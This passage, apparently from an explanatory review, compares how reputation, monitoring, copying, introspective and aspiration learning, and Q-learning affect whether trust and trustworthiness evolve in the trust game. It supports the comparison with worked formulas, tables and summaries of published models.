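Manapat, Nowak and Rand (2013), in *Information, irrationality, and the evolution of trust*, studied a richer model of this kind, in which trustees can return any fraction of what they receive. ProSocial World's *The Evolution of Trust* (2013), a summary by one of the three, describes the same pattern, in which everyone becomes trusting and trustworthy when information is common enough, and the population keeps cycling between trust and distrust when information is at intermediate levels. Manapat and Rand (2012), in *Delayed and Inconsistent Information and the Evolution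 of Trust*, found that trust can evolve even when the information is out of date or unreliable.

Repeated contact works much the same way. If a trustor invests until the first betrayal, and each meeting leads to another with probability d, an honest trustee can expect a total of (1 − ω)gx/(1 − d), while one who betrays at once gets gx. Honesty earns more if d is greater than ω, which is the same condition as for k.

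### Who pays for the information?

These calculations assume that information has no cost. But if everyone is honest, there is no reason to bear the cost of checking, and once nobody checks, betrayal becomes advantageous again. *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (McNamara, Stephens and colleagues, 2008) showed how checking can survive despite its cost.

In one example, both players earn 0.56 if the trustor does not trust. If the trustor trusts, both earn 0.77 when the trustee is honest, but a trustee who betrays earns 1 and leaves the trustor with nothing. Each trustee has a fixed probability h of being honest, which can be any value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

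A trustor always trusts, never trusts, or monitors. Monitoring lowers the trustor's payoff by 0.04 and reveals two of the trustee's past decisions. Strict monitors trust only if both decisions were honest, while lenient monitors trust if at least one was. Strategies spread within each role in proportion to their payoffs, and mutation keeps producing small changes in h.

If all trustees have the same h, monitoring is a waste of money, because either always trusting or never trusting does at least as well without the fee. Monitoring can be worth the fee when trustees differ. If half of them are always honest and half never are, a trustor who always trusts earns 0.385 on average, one who never trusts earns 0.56, and one who monitors earns 0.625 after paying the fee.

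Trustees earn 1 − 0.23h from a trustor who always trusts, so against such trustors it is best never to be honest. From a strict monitor they earn

0.56 + 0.44h² − 0.23h³

which rises all the way to h = 1. The last column of the table shows what trustees earn when about 48% of the trustors they meet always trust and 52% are strict monitors. (Trustors who never trust pay every trustee 0.56, so they make no difference to the comparison.)

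| Trustee is honest | Earns from those who always trust | Earns from strict monitors | Earns from the mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Half the time | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 96% of the time | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Trustees who are honest half the time do worst. They fail most checks and also give up money by sometimes being honest with trustors who never check. Selection therefore splits the trustees into betrayers and people who are nearly always honest. This split makes monitoring worthwhile, which in turn rewards honesty. In the full simulation, with mutation and both kinds of monitor, McNamara and colleagues found a stable population with both groups of trustees, some trustors who always trust, some who never trust and some who monitor.

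Other parameter values led to cycles, especially when monitors could see more than two decisions. Without monitoring, the most common value of h was always zero.

The result fits the experiments better than a population of identical people would, because in the original trust experiment many trustees returned almost nothing and many others returned more than the trustor had sent. The main weakness, which McNamara and colleagues partly acknowledge, is the assumption that monitors can always see two past decisions, no matter how rarely anyone trusts. In a population that has stopped trusting, trustees would make no decisions for monitors to see.

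*Coevolution of Trustful Buyers and Cooperative Sellers in the Trust Game* (Masuda and Nakamura, 2012) examines where reputations come from, using a model of an online market in which some buyers rate sellers honestly and the rest give everyone a good rating. Buyers and sellers copy successful members of their own group. If enough buyers rate honestly, there is a stable state in which most sellers are honest. The required share was 60% in one example and 3.8% in another.

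In this state, some buyers check the ratings and others buy from anyone, because ratings are sometimes wrong. When nearly all sellers are honest, most of the deals a buyer turns down over a bad rating would have been good.

A state in which nobody buys and all sellers cheat is also stable, so reputation can protect existing trust but may not be able to create it. The model also assumes that rating does not lower a buyer's payoff and that the share of honest raters never changes. Masuda and Nakamura point out that real buyers may be tempted to stop rating, and that cooperation disappears if too many do.

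### Is reputation just a way to save the theory?

Lim objects that earlier researchers explained trust with mechanisms borrowed from other games, and that reputation requires mental abilities many animals lack. This criticism has some merit, because when a theory predicts no trust and people do trust, researchers can always look for an extra mechanism that produces the right prediction.

But reputation is a much better candidate than most. We can observe it directly, in online ratings for example, and it acts on trustees, which is where the basic model fails. It can also be tested, because it implies that better information should increase honesty. Masuda and Nakamura cite laboratory studies in which reputation did increase cooperation, and Manapat and colleagues tested their theory in large online experiments. By comparison, explanations in which trust survives because a wealthy hub happens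 to lose money on it, or because trustees barely notice their earnings, seem much more like assumptions added to save the model.

Berg and colleagues designed their experiment to exclude reputation and repeated contact, yet people still trusted and repaid trust. Manapat and colleagues answer that people acquired their habits in settings where others often knew how they had behaved, and bring those habits into the laboratory. For trustors this follows from the model, since investing in strangers is profitable when most trustees are honest. For trustees the explanation also requires that they behave the same way whether or not anyone knows their record. A trustee who could tell when their record was known would earn more by being honest only then, and participants in a double-blind experiment have been told that no one will know what they did.

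Even if the explanation is right, it gives little support to imitation. Information makes honesty profitable, and a trustee could discover that from their own earnings without looking at anyone else's.

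## Do people who judge by their own payoffs cooperate more than people who copy?

People who judge by their own payoffs sometimes cooperate more than people who copy, but the reasons do little to explain trust. They are good at learning to cooperate when cooperation already benefits them. They also behave more randomly than copiers when payoffs have little influence on their choices, which produces some cooperation by chance. Neither tendency gives a trustee a reason to return money to a stranger. One very simple form of individual learning follows the same equations as copying, so trust collapses there too.

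### Introspection dynamics

Couto, Giaimo and Hilbe (2022), in *Introspection dynamics*, proposed a learning rule for two players who may have different options and different payoffs. Copying makes little sense for such players. A trustee can't learn whether to repay trust by watching a trustor, and someone with little money may do badly by copying someone who has a lot. Under introspection dynamics, each step goes as follows:

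1. Chance selects one player to reconsider their action.
2. The player considers one alternative, chosen at random from their other actions.
3. The player works out what the alternative would have earned if everyone else had acted in the same way.
4. The player switches to the alternative with probability 1 / (1 + exp[−β(alternative payoff − current payoff)]).

The curve is the same as in the Fermi rule, but both payoffs belong to the same player. A player can also take up an action that nobody else is using, so a behaviour that has disappeared can return without mutation.

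The public goods game shows what the rule predicts for cooperation. Someone who contributes c units loses c(1 − r/N), whatever the others do. In the long run, an introspective player contributes with probability

1 / (1 + exp[βc(1 − r/N)])

The frequency of cooperation is below one half when r is less than N and above one half when r is greater. *Introspection Dynamics in Asymmetric Multiplayer Games* (Couto and Pal, 2023) derives results of this kind for groups of any size whose players may differ. In one example, three players can each provide a benefit of 2, which the group shares equally. Contributing costs 1 for two of the players and 1.5 for the third. Each player would do better by not contributing, yet at β = 1 the first two contribute 42% of the time and the third 30% of the time.

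That cooperation comes from noise, and it would almost vanish at a high β. But noise affects the two families of rules differently. One example is a single public goods game with 20 players in which each can contribute 1 unit, r is 10 and β is only 0.1. A contributor loses 0.5, so an introspective player contributes 49% of the time. If the players instead copy each other by the Fermi rule, and mutations are rare, all 20 contribute about 13% of the time and none contribute the rest of the time.

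Copying produces less cooperation partly because a copier compares two people, and a non-contributor always earns 1 unit more than a contributor. The larger reason is that a behaviour has to spread from one person to all 20, and the same small bias against contributors applies at each of the 19 steps. The bias compounds into a large disadvantage, whereas someone who judges by their own payoffs faces it only once. Such people can therefore cooperate much more than copiers, but in this example they do so because they choose almost at random.

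### Aspiration dynamics

Under aspiration dynamics, a randomly chosen player compares their payoff π with a target A, and switches to their other action with probability

1 / (1 + exp[β(π − A)])

With a target of 1.25 and β = 10, for example, a player who earns 1.5 switches actions 8% of the time. A player who earns 1 is dissatisfied and switches 92% of the time, despite having no evidence that the other action is better.

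The target therefore strongly affects the outcome. *The Cooperation Ceiling*, by Harry Foster, Vince Knight and Sebastian Krapohl, describes this effect in the public goods game when contributing is profitable. If the target is very low, players who contribute nothing are content and don't change. If it is higher than any player can earn, all players keep switching and cooperation stays close to one half. Players treat the two actions differently only if the target lies between the payoffs of contributors and non-contributors.

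### A learner whose habits change like a population

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, showed that learning from one's own payoffs can lead to the same equation as evolution in a large population. They started from a model that the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller developed in the 1950s. In the version that later researchers call Cross learning, the learner has a probability of taking each action but keeps no record of past payoffs.

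Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and that the learner takes action A with probability y. As Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, set out the rule, a payoff of u from action A raises y by αu(1 − y), where α is the learning rate. A payoff of u from the only other action, B, lowers y by αuy. The learner takes A with probability y and B with probability 1 − y, so the expected change in y is

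y × αu_A(1 − y) − (1 − y) × αu_B y = αy(1 − y)(u_A − u_B)

This is the replicator equation multiplied by α, except that y is the probability that one person uses A, not the share of people in a population who use A.

Suppose a trustor and a trustee play the standard trust game repeatedly as Cross learners, with all payoffs divided by 3 to keep them between 0 and 1. The trustor's probability of trusting and the trustee's probability of reciprocating follow the same two equations that described imitation in large populations. If both probabilities start at 50% and the learning rate is very small, the trustor gradually stops trusting. The trustee ends up with a 13% chance of reciprocating, the same as for copiers, even though neither player ever looks at anyone else's payoff.

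The equivalence holds only as the learning rate approaches zero, when good and bad luck average out. At a higher learning rate, a player may become fixed on a poor action, because any positive payoff makes the action that produced it more likely. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) points out that a Cross learner stops changing once the probability of an action reaches 0 or 1. Ianni (2011) objects that Cross learners may fail what seems a minimum requirement for a theory of learning, which is to learn an equilibrium action when every alternative gives a lower payoff. Börgers and Sarin also found that their more general model matches the replicator equation only under certain conditions. Otherwise, its behaviour also reflects "probability matching", the tendency to choose an action about as often as it succeeds.

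Still, the result rules out any general claim that individual learners cooperate more than copiers. Cross learners can only reinforce what they do, just as copiers can only copy what somebody is doing. In both cases, rare behaviour changes slowly even if it would give a high payoff, which is why the factor y(1 − y) appears in both equations. An introspective player considers the alternative however rarely they use it, so the two families differ most when it matters whether players consider rare behaviour.

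### A limit of one half

*The Cooperation Ceiling* proves a limit on how much cooperation copying can support. If every defector earns more than every cooperator whenever both are present, and mutation is equally likely to produce either behaviour, then the average share of cooperators in the long run is at most one half. The theorem covers the Moran process, the Fermi rule and other copying rules that have no built-in preference for either action and make people more likely to adopt an action when those who use it earn more.

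The proof compares the real population with an imaginary one in which, in any mixed state, everyone gets the payoff of the real population's worst-paid defector. Every cooperator earns more than in the real population, and no defector does. People in the imaginary population are therefore more likely to copy cooperators and no more likely to copy defectors, so cooperation does at least as well there as in the real one.

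In the imaginary population, swapping the names "cooperate" and "defect" would not change the process, so each behaviour has a long-run average frequency of exactly one half.

It remains to show that an advantage for cooperation at one moment can't become a disadvantage later. We can compare two copies of the equal-payoff population, where the first starts with all the cooperators of the second and perhaps some more. If the same person reconsiders in both copies each time, looks at the same model, and has the same luck, everyone who cooperates in the second copy will always cooperate in the first too. Together with the first step, this means that the real population can't have more cooperation on average than the imaginary equal-payoff one, where the average is one half.

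The theorem applies even when cooperation is in everyone's own interest. Suppose four people play a public goods game with r = 5, and two of them contribute 1 unit each. Everyone receives 2.5 from the pot, so the contributors finish with 1.5 and the others with 2.5. A contributor who copies one of these higher earners reduces the pot, and their own payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.25. An introspective player who is not contributing would instead notice that contributing raises their own payoff from 2.5 to 2.75.

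Foster, Knight and Krapohl calculated long-run cooperation for groups of two to eight players with different levels of wealth. They varied the multiplier r, from a minimum of 0.5 in every group to a maximum of 1.5 times the number of players. They also varied the mutation rate, the size of contributions and the strength of selection. The table gives the percentage of cases in which average cooperation was above one half.

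| Rule | Cases examined | Above one half when r < N | Above one half when r > N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moran process | 28,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Fermi rule | 28,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Introspection | 28,000 | 0% | 90% |
| Aspiration | 280,000 | 0% | 90% |

The other 10% in the last column are probably the cases with β = 0, in which payoffs have no influence and cooperation is exactly one half. In simulations with up to 100 players, introspection still led to cooperation clearly above one half when r was 1.3 times N. Aspiration led to cooperation only just above one half, and by a smaller margin in larger groups.

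Introspection reached 90% cooperation only when r was greater than N. In that case, a contributor gets back more than they put in, so self-interest doesn't conflict with the good of the group. In a real dilemma, where r is between 1 and N, neither form of individual learning ever took cooperation above one half.

The poor performance of copying when r is greater than N also depends on the special assumption that the whole population plays in a single group. A contributor then raises the payoff of everyone they might be compared with. If groups of four form at random from 100 people, most non-contributors gain nothing from a particular contribution. Contributors then earn more on average than non-contributors once r is above about 4.1. This violates the theorem's condition on payoffs, so the theorem no longer applies. In a large population of small groups, copiers too would therefore tend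 to contribute when contributing raises their own payoff.

*The Cooperation Ceiling* also looks at mixed groups of eight, in which some members copy by the Moran process and the others use introspection. When r was greater than N, enough introspective members could raise cooperation above one half. More were needed if the copiers responded strongly to payoffs or the introspective members responded weakly. When r was less than N, adding introspective members reduced cooperation. The earlier example of 20 players, in which introspection led to more cooperation than copying, differs because its β was very low, so the introspective players barely responded to their losses. Players who do respond to those losses will stop contributing, even without a richer neighbour to copy.

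### Aspirations and networks

Networks had very different effects on trust under imitation, depending on the exact copying rule and the type of network. Aspiration dynamics are much less sensitive to such details. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations*, studied games with two actions, A and B, on networks where people can have different numbers of contacts and meet some of them more often than others. Let a and b be the payoffs of an A player who meets an A player and a B player, and let c and d be the corresponding payoffs of a B player. Under weak selection, A is more common than B in the long run if

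a + b > c + d

The condition doesn't depend on the network, people's targets, or the exact curve relating each person's dissatisfaction to their chance of switching.

The case where payoffs have almost no influence shows why. Under aspiration dynamics, everyone then switches between A and B independently, so about half of any person's contacts use A, wherever that person is in the network. An A player earns (a + b)/2 on average and a B player (c + d)/2. People are more satisfied with the action that has the higher average payoff, so they keep it for longer. When people copy their contacts instead, neighbours come to resemble each other even if payoffs have no influence. How closely they do so depends on the network and the copying rule.

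Zhou and colleagues tested their condition in simulations of 1,000 people with six contacts each on average. They used random, regular and scale-free networks, each with three ways of distributing the frequency of contacts. With b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1, the condition predicts that A becomes the more common action when a rises above 6, and this happened on every network. They also examined all 112 connected networks of six people. Giving each person a different response curve did not change the threshold under aspiration dynamics, but under copying even one person with a different curve could shift it.

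This makes predictions more reliable but no more favourable to cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this account, the payoffs are 1 and −0.2 for cooperating, which add up to 0.8, and 1.2 and 0 for defecting, which add up to 1.2. People therefore defect more often on every network. Zhou and colleagues found that cooperation can win if people have higher targets when they defect than when they cooperate. In this example, the targets would have to differ by more than 0.2. It is not obvious why people would have higher targets when they defect.

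The same reasoning applies to the trust game when selection is weak. About half of all trustors trust and half of all trustees are honest, and at that split both trusting and honesty earn less than their alternatives. Trust and trustworthiness therefore end up slightly below one half on every network. If gω were greater than 2, trust would rise above one half, but trustworthiness would stay below it. Zhou and colleagues warn that the theory, which assumes weak selection, may fail when people respond strongly to payoffs.

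### The trust game between two introspective players

The rules differ more clearly under strong selection, where a player always switches if the alternative has a higher payoff, never switches if it has a lower payoff, and switches half the time if the payoffs are equal. The following comparison is a calculation for the standard game, not a published finding.

Suppose first that one trustor and one trustee always play each other. TR now means that the trustor trusts and the trustee would reciprocate, and the other pairs of letters work the same way. The two players are equally likely to be the next to reconsider.

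| Current state | What happens when a player reconsiders | Share of time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TR | The trustee could earn 3 instead of 1.5, and switches to betrayal (TB) | 1/6 |
| TB | The trustor could earn 1 instead of 0, and stops trusting (NB) | 1/6 |
| NB | The trustee earns 0 either way, and becomes honest half the time (NR) | 1/2 |
| NR | The trustor could earn 1.5 instead of 1, and trusts (TR); the trustee earns 0 either way, and becomes a betrayer half the time (NB) | 1/6 |

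The pair therefore cycles through TR, TB, NB and NR, occasionally stepping back from NR to NB. In the long run, the pair must enter each state as often as it leaves it, which determines the share of time it spends in each. The moves from NR to TR, from TR to TB and from TB to NB all happen at the same rate, so the pair spends equal time, say 1 unit, in each of NR, TR and TB. It enters NB from TB at full speed and from NR at half speed, which makes 1.5. It leaves NB only at half speed, so it must spend 3 units there. The trustor trusts only in TR and TB, which take up 2 of the 6 units, or one third of the time.

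### The trust game among copiers

Now suppose that there are M trustors and M trustees, who copy only people in their own role. They use the Fermi rule with strong selection, and each person's payoff is an average over everyone in the other role. Mutations are so rare that each new behaviour takes over or disappears before the next mutation occurs. So almost all the time, all trustors behave alike and so do all trustees. This gives the same four states, with TR now meaning that all trustors trust and all trustees are honest.

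A mutant who earns more than the rest of their own population always takes it over, and one who earns less always disappears. A mutant trustee whom nobody trusts earns the same as the other trustees, so the mutant's behaviour takes over only by neutral drift, with probability 1/M, where M is the number of trustees.

The population goes through the same cycle as the pair, but the half in the previous calculation becomes 1/M. It again spends equal time in NR, TR and TB. It enters NB at a rate of 1 + 1/M and leaves at a rate of 1/M, so it spends M + 1 units there. The total is M + 4 units, and trustors trust for 2 of them. The share of time with trust is therefore

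2 / (M + 4)

With 50 people in each role this is 3.7%, and with 500 it is 0.4%.

### Why the introspective pair trusts more

Both results are cases of one formula. If e is the chance that an untrusted trustee's behaviour changes when an opportunity arises, the share of time with trust is 2e/(1 + 4e). An introspective trustee has e = 1/2, and a population of copying trustees has e = 1/M. When M = 2, the share under copying is one third, the same as for the introspective pair.

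The whole gap comes from how quickly trustees drift back to honesty when nobody trusts them. Under introspection, a single trustee has an even chance of changing their mind, whereas under copying the change has to spread by chance through a whole population. Introspection doesn't make betrayal any less tempting or shorter-lived once trust exists.

An average of one third is not far below the roughly half of their money that people send in experiments. But this is weak evidence that introspection explains trust, because the prediction depends on what people do when their choice doesn't affect their earnings. If they always kept their current behaviour in such cases, e would be 0 and an introspective pair would stay in NB forever. If they always switched, trust would rise to 40%.

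The cycle also requires that trustors who keep their money know their partner has become honest. In a real one-shot game they would not find out, because the trustee has nothing to return. Without this knowledge, the step from NR to TR could not happen by introspection.

### What changes in a large introspective population?

The comparison so far has changed both the learning rule and the number of people. To separate their effects, suppose large numbers of introspective trustors and trustees meet at random. The result depends on which encounters they think about.

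If players consider only their latest partner, a trustor who reconsiders will trust if that partner is honest. The share of trustors who trust, p, therefore moves towards the share of trustees who are honest, q, so in the long run p = q. A trustee who reconsiders chooses betrayal if their latest partner trusted them, and otherwise chooses at random, which gives q = (1 − p)/2. Together, the equations give p = q = 1/3, the same as for the pair.

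If people who judge by their own payoffs consider their average payoff against everyone, trust disappears. Honesty can't give trustees a higher payoff than betrayal, so no more than half of them are honest in the long run. But trusting is profitable only if more than two thirds of trustees are honest. Trustors therefore stop trusting, and trustees, whose choice no longer affects their payoff, drift to an even split between honesty and betrayal. A less extreme β of 10 gives nearly the same result, with 2% of trustors trusting and 42% of trustees honest.

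| Who learns, and from what | Trust | Trustworthiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Introspective pair | 33% | 33% |
| 50 trustors and 50 trustees who copy | 4% | 4% |
| Large introspective population, latest partner only | 33% | 33% |
| Large introspective population, average of two latest partners | 14% | 37% |
| Large introspective population, average of everyone | 0% | 50% |

Introspective people in this game therefore trust more when they know less. Those who judge by one encounter are often misled by a single honest partner, and this mistake sustains trust. If they knew how the whole population behaved, they would correctly conclude that they would do better not to trust. With that knowledge, introspection leads to the same level of trust as copying, and the two differ only in how many untested trustees would have been honest if trusted.

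### Why trustworthiness never exceeds one half

In all of these cases, trustees are honest at most half the time, and this would be true at any strength of selection. In a single encounter, a betrayer earns 1.5 more than an honest trustee if the trustor trusts, and the same amount if the trustor doesn't.

Couto and Pal show that, in games with two actions, introspection has the same long-run results as logit dynamics, in which a player picks an action afresh with probabilities that depend on the payoffs. Whatever a trustee did before, the chance that they are honest after reconsidering is one half if nobody trusts them and less than one half if somebody does. The long-run rate of honesty among introspective trustees is an average of these chances, so it can't be more than one half.

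When trustees copy and mutations are rare, honesty spreads from one mutant to everyone with a probability of at most 1/M, while betrayal does so with a probability of at least 1/M. Over a long period, honesty must replace betrayal as often as betrayal replaces honesty. Since an honest mutant is no more likely to take over than a betraying one, the population must spend at least as much time with everyone betraying as with everyone honest. This applies the reasoning behind the one-half limit to trustees alone.

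### Trustees who are satisfied with less

Aspiration offers a possible way around the limit, because a trustee who is satisfied with 1.5 may not care that betrayal would earn 3. Suppose that each player in a fixed pair has a target of 1.25 and that selection is strong. In TR both earn 1.5 and neither changes. In TB the trustor earns 0 and stops trusting. In NB and NR both players are dissatisfied, so the pair keeps moving until it happens to reach TR, where it stays, with complete trust and trustworthiness.

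This result depends on the players' targets. A trustor who is satisfied with less than 1 has no reason to stop keeping the money, so trust lasts only in a pair that starts in TR. If the trustee wants 2 instead of 1.25, they grow dissatisfied with honest trade, and the pair goes back to cycling. The trustor then trusts 57% of the time, but the trustee is honest only 29% of the time. Even with the original targets, mistakes at β = 10 lower trust from 100% to 76% and trustworthiness to 68%.

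The pair also has to stay together. If people with targets of 1.25 meet a new partner each time and judge by that encounter, two thirds of trustors still trust, because those who keep their money are never satisfied with 1 unit. But only half of the trustees are honest, because a betrayer's next partner is as likely to trust them as to trust anyone else, which gives the betrayer no reason to change. In a fixed pair, a trustee who betrays soon faces a trustor who keeps the money. The trustee then earns nothing, becomes dissatisfied, and goes back to being honest.

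## Can memory and concern for the future produce trust on their own?

Memory and concern for the future can't produce trust on their own, though they can produce a lot of it between two players who keep meeting. A trustee who cares about the future has a reason to be honest only if being honest now changes how others treat them later. In the models with high trust, the trustor remembers what the trustee did and responds to it. People who copy each other also come to cooperate under those conditions, so the repeated meetings explain much of the trust.

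### How Q-learning works

The individual learners in the previous section judged an action by what it had just earned or would have earned. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, also accounts for the situation, or state, that the action leads to. For each state s and action a, the learner stores a number Q(s, a) in its Q-table. This number estimates the learner's total earnings from taking action a in state s onward, with later earnings counting for less.

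A round has three steps:

1. The learner chooses the action with the highest value in the current state. With a small probability ε, the exploration rate, it chooses at random instead.
2. It receives a payoff and finds itself in a new state.
3. It updates the value of the action it took:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (payoff + γ × best value in the new state)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old estimate that the latest experience replaces, so a small α means a long memory. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, is the weight given to future payoffs. At γ = 0, only the immediate payoff matters.

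Suppose a trustee plays the standard game many times against the same trustor, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. In the last round the trustor invested and the trustee was honest. The trustee currently values honesty and betrayal equally in this state, at 5. The best value in the next state is also 5 if the trustee is honest again, but only 2 after a betrayal, because this trustor tends to stop investing. If the trustee now betrays, the value of betrayal becomes

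0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (3 + 0.9 × 2) = 4.98

If the trustee is honest, the value of honesty becomes

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (1.5 + 0.9 × 5) = 5.10

After trying both honesty and betrayal, the trustee prefers honesty in this state, although betrayal gave twice the immediate payoff. A short-sighted trustee with γ = 0.1 prefers betrayal after the same experiences.

| Trustee's choice | Payoff now | Best value in next state | New value if γ = 0.9 | New value if γ = 0.1 |
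| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty | 1.5 | 5 | 5.10 | 4.70 |
| Betrayal | 3 | 2 | 4.98 | 4.82 |

The learning rate, α, determines how much a single mistake changes what the trustee has learned. Suppose the trustee is ready to be honest but the trustor keeps the money by mistake, so the trustee earns nothing and moves to a state with a value of 2. With γ = 0.9, the value of honesty falls from 5 to 4.68 if α = 0.1. If α = 0.9, it falls to 2.12, so one mistake erases most of what the trustee had learned.

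### Two learners who take turns

*Decoding trust* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies this rule to two players who alternate as trustor and trustee and do not copy each other. Each player has a Q-table for each role. The state is what the trustor and trustee did in the last round, so there are four states: TR, TB, NR and NB. The payoffs are those of the standard case (x = 1, g = 3, ω = 0.5). Once learning has settled, players explore in 1% of rounds.

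When α is small and γ is large, players both trust and reciprocate more than 60% of the time. Trust stays low if α is 0.9 or γ is 0.1. Whatever the values of α and γ, players who trust as trustors hardly ever betray as trustees. Players who don't trust are about as likely to be honest as not, as we would expect of trustees whom nobody trusts.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, trust first falls and then recovers, in three stages. At the start, the players act at random, so trustees return the money less than half the time and trustors lose by investing. Betrayal pays better than honesty whenever the trustor invests. Both players therefore drift towards NB, as expected of selfish players.

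The trustor then stops investing, and betrayal loses its advantage because the trustee has nothing left to keep. Near round 100, the trustee starts to prefer reciprocation after an NB round. This preference is not yet stable, because the trustee prefers betrayal again after an NR round, and the trustor still refuses to invest in any of the four states.

In the third stage, the trustee's preference for honesty after being trusted begins to recover, and the trustor's willingness to invest recovers later. Each player's change makes the other's more profitable. In the end, the trustee reciprocates in every state. The trustor invests only if the trustee reciprocated last time, so it has in effect learned to punish betrayal.

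The figure of 100 rounds depends on a method used to speed up the simulation, so it can't be used to estimate how fast people might learn. The exploration rate starts high and falls as 4/√t, where t is the round number, and the learning rate falls as 6/√t. At round 100, the players still choose at random 40% of the time, and the learning rate is 0.6. The learning rate doesn't reach 0.1 until round 3,600, and exploration doesn't reach 1% until round 160,000. When Zheng and colleagues kept both rates fixed from the start, the players reached the same outcome but took much longer.

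Exploration also becomes harmful once the players have found a good arrangement, since each random move looks to the partner like a betrayal or a refusal. The share of TR fell steadily as the final exploration rate rose.

### What the trustor can see

The recovery, like the introspective pair's cycle, relies on the assumption that a trustor who keeps the money still learns what the trustee would have done. Here NR and NB are different states, so a trustee with nothing to return can win back trust by "reciprocating" at no cost.

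Learners without this information could still get it by occasionally investing at random. But each test would require an investment, and a trustee who had just learned to betray would usually betray them. It would be useful to know whether the recovery still occurs if the model merges NR and NB into a single state.

### How much must the trustee return?

Trust and honesty appeared together only when the returned share ω was between roughly 1/g and 0.8. The size of the investment did not affect the result.

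The lower limit is the return at which a trustor with an honest partner breaks even. A larger multiplier reduces this limit, which widens the range in which trust appears.

The upper limit of about 0.8 did not depend on the multiplier. *Decoding trust* interprets it as a demand for fairness. On this reading, trustees want to keep at least a fifth of the money, and honesty becomes very common only when they can keep at least half. But these trustees respond only to their own payoffs, not to fairness, so their payoffs must explain the limit.

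A simple calculation suggests one. To keep it short, suppose that the roles are fixed. The discount factor then takes the place of the chance of another meeting in the earlier condition for copiers. Against a trustor who never invests again after a betrayal, honesty is better when

γ > ω

The trustor in the simulation is more forgiving. A trustee can betray, miss one investment, win back trust and betray again, which earns gx every second round and has a total discounted value of gx/(1 − γ²). Constant honesty has a value of (1 − ω)gx/(1 − γ), which is more only when

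γ > ω/(1 − ω)

With γ = 0.9, the trustee should be honest for ω up to 0.9 against the unforgiving trustor and up to 0.47 against the forgiving one. The simulated limit of 0.8 lies between these limits, and 0.47 is close to the value of 0.5 below which honesty became very common. Neither calculated limit depends on g or x, which also fits the simulations. Because roles alternate in the model, this calculation is only a rough guide, but lowering γ would be an easy way to tell the two explanations apart. If honesty rests on the value of future investments, the upper limit should fall as γ falls.

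### Fifty players in a ring

Zheng and colleagues also placed 50 players in a ring, where each plays with two neighbours and can trust one while refusing the other. The state covers the last round with both neighbours, so each Q-table has 16 rows instead of four. With γ = 0.98 and exploration in 0.1% of rounds, the share of TR settled at about 70%.

This extends the result to more people, but not to strangers, because the same neighbours meet in every round and remember what happened. Zheng and colleagues observe that trust forms separately within each pair, so they expect similar results on other networks.

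### Are inner factors enough?

*Decoding trust* concludes that past experience and expected future returns, which it calls endogenous factors, are enough to produce trust. It contrasts them with the outside factors, such as reputation, that models of copying have needed. The 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues, which has the same lead author as *Decoding trust*, repeats the claim and makes a similar one about fairness in bargaining.

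The imitation model by Kumar and colleagues, in which trust died out, differs from *Decoding trust* in more than the learning rule. In the imitation model, people met random partners and their strategies could not depend on what a partner had done before, whereas in *Decoding trust* the same partners meet again and respond to what happened in the last round. Game theorists have long known that repeated meetings and conditional behaviour can support cooperation even among entirely selfish players. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) explains that people who meet repeatedly can use conditional strategies to enforce cooperation that would not be feasible in a single encounter.

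In the worked example, honesty came out ahead because the next state was worth 5 after honesty and 2 after betrayal. Those values differ only because this trustor reacts to what the trustee did in the last round. If the trustee instead met a stranger who knew nothing about that round, the next state would be worth the same after either choice. The two future terms in the update formula would then cancel, leaving betrayal ahead by 0.1 × (3 − 1.5) = 0.15, whatever the value of γ. So a trustee with a perfect memory who cared about the future as much as the present could still learn to betray.

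The condition γ > ω also supports this point. Like the corresponding condition for copiers, it specifies how much future business a trustee must stand to lose, and it doesn't depend on how the trustee learns.

### Q-learners who keep changing partners

*Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies Q-learners without stable partnerships. In its main simulations, 240 investors and 120 trustees have fixed roles, and each investor meets a randomly chosen trustee in each round. The learning rate is 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9 for investors and either 0.95 or 0.8 for trustees. These values are close to the ones that produced high trust between two players.

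The temptation to betray is also much weaker than usual. An honest trustee returns half of the multiplied investment, so betrayal doubles the trustee's payoff in the standard game. In the setting Guo and colleagues examined most closely, betrayal adds only about 21%.

Trust still stayed low. With fixed payoffs, "successful trust", the share of encounters in which the investor invests and the trustee is honest, never averaged more than 21%, even with multipliers of up to 6. With a multiplier of 3.2, it was below 3%, hardly more than random exploration would produce. With multipliers from 3.8 to 5.6, it peaked at 9% to 19% a little after round 3,000, then fell to between 4% and 13% by the end of the 12,000 rounds.

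Trustees hardly learned to be honest. When the multiplier was 3, about half of the investments met an honest trustee, which is what random choice would produce. Most of the trust came from investors who, by assumption, gave losses half as much weight as gains. Concern for the future made these investors willing to invest at lower multipliers, but it did not make trustees trustworthy.

These encounters are not strictly anonymous. Investors keep a score of each trustee's trustworthiness, and trustees get a small direct reward for improving their reputation. Both influences are weak. The score starts at 0.5 and moves by only 5% of the remaining distance after each investment, and investors distinguish just three levels. A trustee would have to betray the same investor eight times in a row to drop to the lowest level, and a given pair meets only once in 120 rounds on average. The reputation reward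 is at most 0.05 per honest act, whereas betraying a single investor earns about 0.3 extra with a multiplier of 3.

A trustee in this model also gets no credit for honesty when nobody invests, so trust cannot return by the route in *Decoding trust*, which involves no loss of payoff.

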